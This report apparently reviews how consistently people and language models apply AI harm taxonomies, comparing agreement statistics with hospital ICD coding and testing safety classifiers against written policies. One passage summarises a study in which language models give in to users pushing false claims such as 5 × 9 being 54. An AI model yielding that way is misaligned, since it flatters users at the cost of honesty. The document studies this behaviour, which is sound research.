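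The auditors should label each event without seeing the company's label or the deadline that follows from it. They will need the original logs and complaints, since a summary by the company's staff could leave out the detail that makes an event reportable. They also need to decide in advance what counts as an error. A wrong choice between two harms with the same deadline matters for statistics but not for the law, so they should count it separately.

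The auditors need testing too. Two of them should independently label at least part of the sample, and the report should give their agreement beside the company's error rate. If both auditors think the company should have reported four of the six missed events, and only one thinks so for the other two, the report should give both numbers. A regulator could then penalise the company for the clear cases and use the disputed ones to improve the codebook. Auditors should also label a few cases that a panel has already ruled on, mixed in with the rest, because two auditors with the same training can make the same mistake.

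If annotators lose pay whenever an auditor disagrees with them, they may learn to predict the auditor's preferences instead of reading the codebook. Measured accuracy would rise, but it could fall when the auditor changes. Project leads whose main goal is better data can avoid this by discussing errors with annotators without punishing them, and by changing auditors occasionally.

To test whether audits make labels more consistent, a project could randomly choose half of its annotators, tell them that auditors will check their work, and give them the results each month. After six months, all the annotators would independently label the same set of new, unaudited incidents. If the audited half agreed with each other more than the other half did, and a separate panel found their labels at least as accurate, the audits would have done more than teach annotators to match one auditor's preferences.

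## How consistently are AI harm taxonomies applied today?

In one of the few published tests, two coders sorted AI incidents into broad harm categories and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, close to the agreement among German hospital coders on ICD chapters. The same two coders agreed less on what had caused the incidents. Most of the other published figures come from small samples, and several don't measure whether two people would choose the same harm category.

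### Coders who work independently

CSET has two people annotate each incident independently before peer review, so agreement between them could be measured. But CSET's description of the procedure gives no agreement figure. Neither does *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025), which counts 214 incidents with CSET labels. The paper reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harms were especially difficult because annotators often can't tell whether such a harm definitely occurred or only might have.

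Someone might still be able to calculate the missing figure. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for the labels of "Annotator 1", which suggests that it kept the two annotators' answers apart. But if reviewers had already corrected those answers, the result would overstate how well the annotators agreed before review.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report agreement between coders. The study covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, most of them from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each incident got one code for harm to the individual child, one for harm to the wider population, and one for the main cause, or failure mode. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing them. Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67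 for failure modes. By the usual standard, both values support only tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

The 0.73 mostly reflects the common harms. Two of the 11 categories, psychological harm and harm to a child's dignity or social identity, account for 884 of the 1,219 incidents coded for individual harm. Only nine incidents are financial and six concern misinformation. A random sample of 150 would contain about one financial case and perhaps no misinformation case, too few to show whether coders apply those categories consistently.

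The coders disagreed most about similar failure modes. They had trouble separating "contextual norms violation" from "governance noncompliance", and improper use from malicious use. The first difficulty matters a good deal because contextual norms violation is the most common failure mode in the data, with 398 incidents.

Allowing only one individual harm per incident also made some incidents hard to code. In one case, a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a loss of rights, not physical harm, because the student wasn't injured. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They coded the harm as loss of life and used the failure mode to record how the chatbot's design had contributed. They thus coded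 harm by its outcome, whereas coders following the WHO's rule for death certificates select the start of the causal chain. Either rule can work, but coders who follow different ones will disagree about cases like this.

Popchanovska and colleagues found a kappa of 0.76 overall and 0.17 for the worst label, but these measure agreement on responses to incidents, not on harms. Their two blind annotators had the same instructions as the language model whose labels the researchers were testing. The instructions listed the label names and some general rules, but left out the detailed boundary rules that the researchers had written while building the taxonomy. A useful and easy next experiment would be to give two new annotators the same 300 records with the boundary rules included.

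### Simpler questions

Raters can disagree even when they don't have to choose from a long list. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for working out whether a particular harm is becoming more common. An analyst starts with a precise question, such as how many conversations a year involve a chatbot encouraging, or failing to discourage, self-harm in American users who came to it for support. Raters then judge separately whether each incident has the subject and the harmful event named in the question, answering "true", "false" or "indeterminate" both times. An incident is a full match if both answers are "true".

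The raters worked on shuffled samples without seeing the software's answers. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of human raters.

| | Self-driving vehicles, injury or damage (three raters) | Chatbots and self-harm (four raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Right event | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Full match | 0.56 | 0.68 |

On both topics, raters agreed more about the event than about the subject. The reports may have lacked the details raters needed. The vehicle question covers only the higher levels of automation, and an article about a crash may not state the vehicle's level. An article about a chatbot may not say where the user lived or whether they had asked for support.

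For vehicles, raters agreed less often on a full match than on either part, because disagreeing about just one part can change the final answer. For chatbots, agreement on a full match fell between the levels of agreement on the two parts. "False" and "indeterminate" count the same when determining a full match, so some disagreements about the subject probably didn't affect the final answer. Mengesha and colleagues warn that three or four raters per topic are too few for a proper statistical comparison.

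### Raters who check someone else's label

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had a language model sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms under 59 labels, 12 broad and 47 narrow. Two researchers then independently judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct for each of 60 posts, which had 129 labels between them. The researchers agreed with each other on 71.7% of the posts.

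That is exactly 43 of 60 posts, so the percentage seems to count posts, not labels. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 81%. The figure also doesn't show how often two people would pick the same labels from the list of 59, because the researchers saw the model's choices first and their task was to judge them, not to look for labels the model had missed.

Rowe and colleagues also report an AC1 of 0.645 and a kappa of 0.309 for the same judgements. The two statistics differ because AC1 estimates chance agreement at about 20% and kappa at about 59%. Rowe and colleagues consider kappa misleadingly low here, since the two researchers judged most of the model's labels correct. But the check is meant to find the posts that the model labelled badly, and the researchers often disagreed about which posts those were. They agreed much better on whether the model was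 right that a post was about an AI harm at all, with 90% agreement on 100 posts and a kappa of 0.78.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives a much higher kappa of 0.92 for 100 incidents labelled with a scheme that includes 24 types of risk. However, this figure measures agreement between one human coder and what appears to be a language model, so it doesn't show how well two people agree.

Datasets of labelled chatbot answers have reported agreement rates for longer. The crowdworkers who labelled the BeaverTails dataset in 2023 agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. That figure doesn't measure how often they chose the same harms from the dataset's 14 categories.

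The AILuminate benchmark uses a majority vote to settle disagreements among its three human raters, which can make a label look more certain than it is. If 60% of all possible raters would call a reply unacceptable, a randomly chosen panel of three would label it unacceptable about 65% of the time and acceptable about 35% of the time. The published label would depend heavily on who happened to be on the panel, so benchmark developers should publish how often their raters were unanimous.

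### How this compares with hospital coding

The table brings together the main results for human raters.

| Source | What the raters did | Cases and raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Chose harm labels independently | 214 incidents, two raters each | No figure found |
| Jiao and colleagues | Chose harm categories independently | 150 incidents, two raters | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Chose one failure mode independently | The same 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
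| Popchanovska and colleagues | Chose from 32 types of response, blind | 300 records, two raters | Kappa 0.76, average Jaccard index 0.68 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Decided whether incidents matched a question, blind | Two topics, three or four raters | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
| Rowe and colleagues | Checked a model's choices from 59 labels | 60 posts, two raters | 71.7%, kappa 0.31, AC1 0.65 |

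The harm categories in the study of children can fairly be compared with ICD chapters, because in both cases coders worked independently and sorted cases into a modest number of broad groups. German coding specialists had a kappa of 0.72 for the chapter of the principal diagnosis, medical managers had 0.71, and two offices coding causes of death had 0.69. With two coders, alpha is almost the same as kappa, so the alpha of 0.73 in the study of children is a similar result. But the coders of the children's incidents belonged to the team that wrote the codebook, while the German coders applied a classification written by others. Outsiders using the children's codebook might agree less.

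The Reddit study is more like the Tasmanian audit, in which a physician and a nurse graded codes they could already see. The Tasmanian reviewers gave the same grade 69.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. Raw agreement was about the same in the two studies, even though the Tasmanian scale had five levels and the Reddit scale had three. After correction for chance, agreement was higher in the Tasmanian audit.

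The German medical students who coded from ready-made lists had an average overlap of 0.87 for chapters, compared with 0.68 for the annotators who labeled responses to incidents. This comparison is weaker because the students' patients all had kidney disease, so the same chapters recurred often, while Popchanovska and colleagues deliberately filled their sample with rare labels.

None of these AI studies shows how well people agree when they choose independently among dozens of narrow harms. Jiao and colleagues assigned narrower codes, such as sexualization and self-harm, but reported no agreement figure for them. Agreement on these codes would probably be lower, as it was for full ICD codes.

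The AI samples are also favourable in some respects. Jiao and colleagues included only incidents with enough detail to code a harm and a failure mode, which removed some of the hardest cases. Even then, they couldn't assign an individual harm to 112 of the 1,331 incidents. In most of the studies, the researchers were testing their own taxonomy and could decide whether to publish the result. A team that found poor agreement might revise its codebook and test it again, or leave the figure out. The published results may therefore be better than those a typical project would get.

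### Severity

There is less evidence on how consistently people rate the severity of harms. Spot checks of the language model that Mylius used suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The gap was much wider for a few incidents, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Ratings differed more often for harms whose severity has to be judged from a report's wording than for harms that can be counted.

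The spot checks compared a model with a person, so they don't show how much two people would disagree. The remaining 80% of ratings may not be reliable either. Many incidents involve only one or two of the ten kinds of harm that the model rated, so a rater who gives zero to all the others will usually be right. For example, two raters would easily agree that a biased hiring tool caused no environmental damage. A better test would have two people rate the same incidents and would report agreement only for harms that at least one of them found.

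The ratings are also ordinal, so they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. A rating of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the ratings as ordinal in a later version of the same data, which has 30 severity ratings for each of 1,498 incidents. A weighted kappa suits such a scale because it counts a three-point disagreement between raters as worse than a one-point disagreement.

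*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) also argues for ordinal scales. It cites earlier work in which curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings because information was missing. In the paper's own experiments with a different database, the ranking of harm categories stayed stable when errors were added to the annotations. So a ranking of harms may be usable even if many individual ratings are doubtful, much as the two German offices produced similar totals for causes of death while disagreeing about individual certificates. This works only if the errors aren't all in the same direction, because averaging more ratings won't correct a bias that every rater shares, such as underestimating psychological harm.

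Mylius does not claim that the same score is equally serious in different categories. A 3 for privacy and a 3 for physical harm may differ greatly in severity, so a database can't use these scores as they stand to choose a primary harm by severity. It would first need a scale that lets annotators compare different kinds of harm.

Disagreements about severity can also change which harms coders record. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two authors kept only the two most severe harms when an incident involved more than two, judging severity by the size of the affected group and of the possible harm. Under this rule, two coders who find the same three harms can record different pairs.

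Coders in the same study had to imagine the worst case if a report didn't show whether anyone had been harmed. In one incident, a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether this was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed that it was and that the user had suffered significant harm. CSET took nearly the opposite approach to discrimination, telling annotators to mark it only on clear evidence. A chart that combined data from the two projects would mix confirmed harms with assumed ones.

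Jiao and colleagues used a separate worst-case flag for incidents in which harm was plausible but unconfirmed. This is safer because users can exclude those incidents. But kappa for the flag was only 0.58, so coders also need a clear rule for when to use it.

Simple counts are easier to agree on but can hide severity. CSET asks annotators to record on its form how many people were injured, and to count a lost limb the same as a scraped elbow.

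### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers would say that high agreement is the wrong goal. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues accept this for taxonomies but not for legal definitions, because conflicting legal definitions leave a company unsure what it has to report.

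Research on chatbot safety strengthens the objection. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to study how people's judgements of safety differ. Between 60 and 70 people in the United States and India rated each of 990 chatbot conversations, and more than 100 Americans rated each of 350. The dataset includes every rating, along with details such as the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can see whether groups judge the same conversation differently. A later dataset, DIVE (2025), does the same for AI-generated images.

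With such data, a 60–40 split is itself a finding. If most young women consider a reply threatening and most older men don't, a single majority label would hide the disagreement and would depend on how many people from each group the project hired. Using a codebook to train all the raters to give the same answer would also hide the disagreement.

Two raters aren't enough to study such differences. If 90% of people would call a message harassment, two randomly chosen raters will still disagree about it 18% of the time, compared with 50% of the time if only half of people would. A single disagreement between two raters therefore can't show whether people in general are evenly split on the message or mostly agree about it.

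### Facts, rules and values

The objection is right about only some disagreements. Two annotators can disagree because they lack a fact, because the codebook is unclear, or because they have different values, and only the last shows a real difference of opinion about harm.

The disagreement over the dog's death comes mainly from missing facts. If a vet's report showed that the dog could have recovered, both coders would probably record a harm. Recording the uncertainty would help more than asking 100 people from different backgrounds, who wouldn't know whether the dog was treatable. Another taxonomy in the AI Incident Database, for technical causes, marks each label as "known" or "potential". According to Paeth and colleagues, it also stores passages from the reports and the annotator's reasoning, so a later editor can upgrade or downgrade a label when new information appears.

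Other disagreements come from the rules for what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Two editors who agree about what happened and how bad it was might still count it differently, one as a single incident and the other as a separate incident for each family. Hospital coders rarely face this problem, because a hospital stay has a clear beginning and end. For AI incidents, the choice can change the numbers greatly. Mengesha and colleagues' software found 12 records from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm, and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

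The confusion between contextual norms violation and governance noncompliance looks like a problem with the rules too. A rule could settle many of these cases, for instance by reserving noncompliance for breaches of a written law or policy, although Jiao and colleagues describe such boundaries as "inherently contested". Improper use and malicious use are harder to separate because the difference depends on what the user intended, and a news report may not include that information.

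Other disagreements come from differing values. In one incident that Paeth and colleagues discuss, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most heavily to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Someone who thinks political polarization harms society will record a harm, while someone who considers polarization an ordinary part of politics may not, even if both accept the same facts and read the same definition. A stricter rule would make their labels match, but only by adopting one person's view.

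Projects can find out which kind of disagreement they have by asking annotators to give reasons for their labels. Ontario's reabstractors gave reasons when they changed a main diagnosis. Annotators of AI incidents could choose from a short list of reasons, such as "the source doesn't say", "two definitions fit" or "I don't consider this harmful".

### Storing every annotator's label

Coders often discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus, which is a reasonable way to produce one label for a chart. But if they overwrite their original answers, nobody can later calculate agreement, see which categories they confused, or check whether one coder usually gave way to the other.

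Suppose 20 people have to decide whether the message "Your religion is a disease", sent to a member of a religious minority, is harassment. Under their codebook, a message is harassment if it threatens or humiliates an identifiable person. Twelve raters say yes and eight say no. A database that stores only the majority label would record the message as harassment and omit the disagreement.

If the developers had all 20 answers with their reasons, they might discover that five of the eight raters who did not label the message harassment had overlooked the word "humiliates" and thought harassment required a threat. The other three might have understood the definition but not considered the message humiliating. The developers could then clarify the definition and ask the five to rate the message again. They should keep the other three answers unchanged, because those raters made no mistake.

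The same stored answers would serve people who want consistent labels or want to study disagreement. A statistician could calculate kappa before and after the change to the definition. A researcher could check whether raters from religious minorities answered differently from the rest, if the raters had agreed to share their religion. In a small team, age and religion alone could identify a rater, so the project might have to release such details only in grouped form.

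Some users will still need a single answer, for example to decide whether to suspend an account or whether a reporting deadline applies. The project should decide in advance how it will turn a split vote into one label, and publish the vote beside the result. A platform could then remove a message automatically if 19 of 20 raters call it harassment, and send it to a human reviewer if only 12 do.

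## Do machine classifiers apply a manual more consistently than people?

A language model that labels the same text twice usually gives nearly the same answer, and its two answers agree more closely than those of two people. But two different models often disagree about as much as two people do. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent labels aren't necessarily correct.

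### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose a model labels an article about the hiring tool that discriminated against applicants and leaked their files. Researchers can check its labels in four ways: run the same model on the article again, run it on a reworded version with the same facts, have a second model label the article, or compare the labels with a carefully made reference. A model that always answers only "privacy" passes the first check but fails the last, because it misses the discrimination.

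In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had five language models and three people apply a codebook of 72 labels to 2,560 messages from teachers to an AI assistant. A message could get several labels. The researchers ran four of the models twice, and each model gave exactly the same set of labels both times to between 71% and 99% of the messages. Different coders agreed much less. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two sets of labels, averaged 0.52 for two people and 0.30 for a model and a person, and ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 for pairs of models.

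The repeat-run figures somewhat overstate the models' consistency, because the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible. A fair human comparison would also use one person coding the same messages twice, weeks apart, rather than two people coding them once each.

Researchers seem to have studied rewording least, and they often reword the instructions but rarely the case. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that small changes to the instructions affected most models' answers more on texts that people disagreed about. For AI incidents, rewording the case matters more, since two newspapers will describe the same event differently. A project could have an editor rewrite 100 incident summaries without changing any facts, then count how many labels change.

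### Machines and the ICD manual

Medical coding tests whether a machine can follow a long manual. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates a human coder's steps. It finds the relevant passages in a record, looks them up in the Alphabetic Index, checks the candidate codes against the rules for their chapter, and resolves conflicts between codes.

Studies of such systems usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

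F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the hospital assigned ten codes and the system submits eight, six of which match, then precision is 6/8 (0.75), recall is 6/10 (0.60), and F1 is 0.67. The Jaccard index for the same two sets is 0.50, so the same work scores higher on F1 than on Jaccard.

*Code Like Humans* reached an F1 of 0.43 with its largest model when choosing from about 1,000 codes. A smaller model scored 0.38 on that task and 0.32 when choosing from all 70,000 codes. No version assigned exactly the right set of codes to more than about 2% of records.

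Motzfeldt and colleagues also tested whether providing more of the manual helps. They gave one step of the system a list of candidate codes, then added short descriptions, and then added the guidelines for the chapter. Each addition improved its choices, and the guidelines helped most when there were many candidates. But the researchers always included the correct codes in the list, so the model never had to find them itself.

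### The codes that nobody looked up

The main difficulty in a later test was finding the codes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Eng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries from one American institution, including 153 with codes for injuries or their external causes. These codes depend on one another. A patient who breaks a hip on the stairs needs a code for the fracture, another for the fall and another for the place, and some of the codes must end in the same character.

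The study compared three kinds of system. PLM-ICD, an older classifier, was trained on past records and does not use the manual. The *Code Like Humans* workflow runs its steps in a fixed order. The third system was an agent, a model that chooses its own next step, with tools for searching the index, the code lists and the guidelines. In the table, rare codes are those that appeared at most 100 times in the training records, and common codes are those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

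| System | All codes: rare | All codes: common | Injuries and causes: rare | Injuries and causes: uncommon | Injuries and causes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifier | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Fixed workflow with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The workflow was the best system for rare codes in general but almost useless for injuries, although it used the same model as the agent. It retrieves candidate codes once, from passages in the record, so it misses codes that a rule requires when the record has no matching passage. One example is the code for the place of an accident, which the agent's instructions required even when the place wasn't in the record.

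The older classifier did about as well as the agent on the rarer injury codes and better on the common ones. It had probably learned the hospital's habits, such as adding a place code to most injuries. A system can therefore match a hospital's codes fairly well without applying any rules, as long as those habits don't change.

Eng and colleagues found that 66% of the injury codes the agents missed, and 79% to 86% of the external cause codes they missed, had never appeared in any of their searches. Errors in the last character explained at most 3% of the misses. The agents could usually apply a rule once they had found the right code, but they often didn't know to look for another one. An AI codebook could reduce this problem by listing related labels in each entry, as the ICD does with its "code also" notes.

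The researchers then removed the instruction on which external-cause codes to add after an injury, and in what order. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same without it. GPT-5.2 did about as well as before on the rarer codes, but its F1 on common ones fell from 0.32 to 0.09. The samples were small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a rule that one model doesn't need may be essential for another, so testing a single model may not show whether a developer can safely drop the rule.

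The other models in the study were GLM-5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3. Across all six, the agent's F1 on injury and external-cause codes ranged from 0.15 to 0.36. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, may do better.

These scores are low, but human coders also disagree with each other. The German medical managers' average overlap of 0.21 on full codes corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.35, no better than the agent's result for rare codes in general. The comparison is loose because the managers used a different version of the ICD and the researchers compared them with each other. A fair test would have a second human coder recode the same American summaries.

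### When the reference is at fault

Some of the codes counted as machine errors may be correct. In one of Eng and colleagues' examples, a doctor had written "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis" for a hospital patient with abdominal pain. The agent found the rule on uncertain diagnoses and correctly coded both. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, which the record listed under past illnesses. The agent lost points for this because the hospital's coders had left it out, but the researchers consider the agent's choice defensible.

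Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *LearnActCoder*, had GPT-5 code 25 discharge summaries and found 1,028 such mismatches with the hospital's billing codes. In 24.9% of these, the summary alone didn't seem to support the hospital's code or settle the question. Nearly all of them were codes that the system had "missed", and they made up 44% of all its missed codes. The hospital's coders may have found the information elsewhere in the patient's chart, which a system that reads only the summary can't do, however well it applies the manual.

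A language model sorted these mismatches, and no professional coder checked its work, so the 24.9% is only an estimate. But it shows why an F1 of 1 is an unrealistic target on these records.

Ghaffari and colleagues also turned the mismatches into short written lessons and gave them to the system before it coded new summaries. This resembles the searchable record of past decisions proposed earlier for AI annotators. For procedure codes, F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.17 with the lessons, but by only about 0.005 when the system got raw examples of past errors instead. For ICD-10 diagnoses, the lessons made the system more cautious. Precision rose by 4.2 percentage points and recall fell by 3.1, so F1 hardly changed. An AI project with such a record should therefore check whether the record makes annotators more accurate or just more reluctant to assign labels.

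### Language models as coders of ordinary text

Outside medicine, researchers increasingly use language models to code news articles, speeches and conversations. Nakamura and colleagues used 13 models to repeat yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers also coded the same texts themselves. On the seven tasks where they agreed most, their agreement, measured by alpha, averaged 0.61, and agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, the human average was 0.28 and the models' range was 0.29 to 0.44.

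Models also disagreed with each other more often on the texts that divided people. On the seven more reliable tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different answers about 8% of the time when all three people had agreed, and 25% of the time when they had not. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the texts or the codebook, and that replacing people with machines won't remove it.

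A better codebook can reduce some of the disagreement. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among themselves rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models agreed with them more than before. Two of the smaller, older models did worse with the longer instructions. This comes close to the missing test of whether more rules make coders agree, and the result suggests they do. But the three coders had written the new rules themselves and had already coded the same texts once, so other coders might gain less.

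Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, examines how 60 language models respond when a user keeps pushing them, for example to accept that 5 × 9 is 54. Six other models labelled each conversation according to whether the model had held its position or given in. On a set of 198 conversations, their agreement with Parikh's own labels rose from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.81 with simple rules written in advance to 0.84 to 0.91 with the finished codebook. Parikh also attributes the gain to the codebook, "not the coders' general competence". Since Parikh both wrote the codebook and supplied the reference labels, the gain shows that the codebook conveyed one person's judgement well, but it doesn't show whether that judgement was right.

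The six models were also more consistent than people on a harder task, labeling how each model being studied had resisted or given in. Their alpha on 50 conversations was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for Parikh and two assistants who each had about 45 minutes of training. Parikh tried and rejected a further codebook revision that made the six models agree more with each other but no more with any of the people. Rejecting it seems right, because the six models might just have converged on the same misreading.

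People can also share a misreading. Liu and colleagues asked an education researcher to compare pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. When the researcher had a clear preference between a person's labels and a model's, it was for the person's 51.5% of the time, nearly a tie. Based on the agreement figures alone, one would have expected the researcher to prefer the person's labels far more often.

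The results for single labels explain part of this. People agreed fairly well on when to use the label for English language skills, with a Jaccard index of 0.48. But in disputed cases the expert approved 61% of the models' uses of it and only 30% of the people's. The human coders had apparently all applied the label in a way the expert found unsuitable, which could not be seen from their agreement alone. For the label "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting help to pupils' different levels, the expert approved 86% of the people's disputed uses and 27% of the models'. These percentages rest on one expert's judgments, often of fewer than 20 disputed cases per label, so another expert might have sided with different coders.

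In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for machines. They tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from around the world. For six features, such as singing or marching in time, the average kappa was 0.57 between two people and only 0.23 between pairs of models. On a list of 115 features, the best model's F1 against an expert's labels was 0.41.

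The choice of models partly explains the low agreement. Two of the seven were very small, and one of these marked nearly every feature as present, which lowers the average. The larger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, were older than the best models in Parikh's study. The material was also difficult. People agreed almost perfectly on whether participants sang together (kappa 0.92), but the best model reached an F1 of only 0.75. A model that labels American news stories well may therefore do worse on incidents from places and cultures that its training data rarely cover.

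### Voting on harm labels

Developers often try to make machine labels more reliable by having several models, or several runs of one model, vote. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) vote on 6,639 reported incidents. The models chose from 20 categories of security risk or marked an incident as outside the list.

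The vote's accuracy varied widely between categories. When the models filed an incident under prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, they were right 93% of the time. When they filed one under weaknesses in the databases that models use to search text by meaning, they were right only 13% of the time, often because they confused this category with tampered training data. Lambros and Wilson attribute the differences to how clearly each definition separates its category from similar ones. If a definition is unclear, all three models can make the same mistake, and a vote won't correct it.

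Some boundaries were hard for people as well. A fake political video could be misinformation, deliberate abuse of AI, or an attack that gets past safety filters by using video. The researchers regard this overlap as a fault in the categories. They checked precision only on security reports, so the 93% shouldn't be applied to the other 342 incidents, which cover harms such as discrimination and deepfakes.

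One classifier in the study could not answer "none of these", so it gave every incident a category, although about 38% of the incidents a person had checked belonged in none. It could give identical answers on every run and still inflate the counts. A harm codebook for machines needs an explicit label for out-of-scope cases, and its developers should check that the model uses it.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) instead had GPT-4o classify each AI risk or incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. The results matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Accuracy was 83% on a larger collection of risks that researchers had already sorted into seven categories.

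Taking a majority vote across runs mainly reinforces the answer the model already tends to give. Suppose a model labels a case "misinformation" in 70% of runs and "discrimination" in 30%. If the runs are independent, the majority of three will be "misinformation" about 78% of the time, which helps if that label is correct and hurts if it isn't. The effect may be small in practice. When Goodall and colleagues took the most common answer from ten runs, F1 typically rose by only 0.01 to 0.02.

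Many of the mismatches Rao and colleagues found were between overlapping categories. For example, one risk was that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and leaks of private data. The reference label was discrimination, and the model's was misinformation. Both labels are reasonable, and they counted as a mismatch only because each risk could have just one label. Allowing several labels would help more in such cases than running the model more times.

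### Safety classifiers and their answer keys

Benchmarks for safety classifiers have the same problem. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) compares seven classifiers on nine benchmarks. LlamaGuard4 had an F1 of 0.98 on one and 0.43 on another. The benchmarks differ in their texts and in what they count as harmful, so either difference could produce such a gap. To separate the two, researchers would have to relabel the same texts under each benchmark's policy.

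Some classifiers can label a case as uncertain, but the benchmarks give no credit for that label. Qwen3Guard, for example, can label content "controversial" when some policies allow it and others forbid it. The benchmarks' answer keys have only "safe" and "unsafe", so testers have to convert "controversial" into one of those before scoring.

Higher scores may also reflect the habits of the people who made the answer key. The best classifier in Zaratiana and colleagues' comparison reached an F1 of 0.87 on *BeaverTails*, whose crowdworkers agreed with each other about 82% of the time. F1 and percent agreement are different measures, but a classifier that already matches the key about as well as the crowdworkers matched each other can learn little more about safety from it.

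### Do policy-reading classifiers read the policy?

*LPG* (2026) tests whether classifiers that are given a written policy actually use it. The researchers took texts that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and had the classifiers judge the texts again. The edited policy allowed the texts, so the verdicts should have changed to "safe".

| Model | F1 with the full policy | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
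|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 0.55 | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, specialised for this task | 0.57 | 36% |

The last two models did equally well on the ordinary test, but DynaGuard usually still labeled the text unsafe when no remaining rule forbade it. Its labels seem to depend on a general sense of what is harmful, much as the American expert coders seemed to judge an office visit as a whole. This approach stops working when a project adopts an unusual rule. An AI incident project could run the same test by deleting one label from its codebook and checking whether the model still applies the idea behind it.

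Training on policies doesn't necessarily solve this. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to a small classifier's training raised its score on one policy benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely improved its scores on two others. The policies came from the training portion of the benchmark where the score rose. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes an image classifier that was trained on a single extreme policy and then labeled every image safe under all the others, which made its answers consistent but useless.

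*SafePyramid* (2026) gives models a harder test, which is to name the rules a text violates, including rules that depend on one another. This is closer to medical coding than labeling a text "safe" or "unsafe" is. Eng and colleagues' results for injuries suggest that models are most likely to fail on interdependent rules.

### One model for everyone

If every incident database used the same model with the same codebook, their labels would almost always match, much as Iris makes statistical offices agree on causes of death. But matching labels would no longer show that the codebook is clear, because the databases would in effect share one coder.

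Suppose five teams label the same 1,000 messages, 100 of which are both harassing and hateful. Each team's human labeler forgets the harassment label on a random 20 of the 100. Any two teams agree on only about 68 of these messages, but a majority vote of the five teams would label about 94 correctly. Now suppose all five teams switch to one model that leaves out the harassment label whenever a message contains a slur, as 60 of the 100 do. The teams agree on every message, but a majority vote finds only 40 of the 100 cases of harassment. Because the missing cases all contain slurs, a study based on these labels would wrongly conclude that harassment rarely involves slurs.

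Real people's errors aren't this random, as the teachers' messages showed, so the vote would help less than in the example. Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Liu and colleagues' study, 32% of the labels that people had assigned weren't assigned by any of the five models. Some of those labels were probably mistakes, but where the people were right, all five models missed the same labels. A model can also learn another model's errors. Zaratiana and colleagues trained their classifier on harm categories that GPT-4.1 had assigned, so the classifier may misunderstand any category that GPT-4.1 misunderstood.

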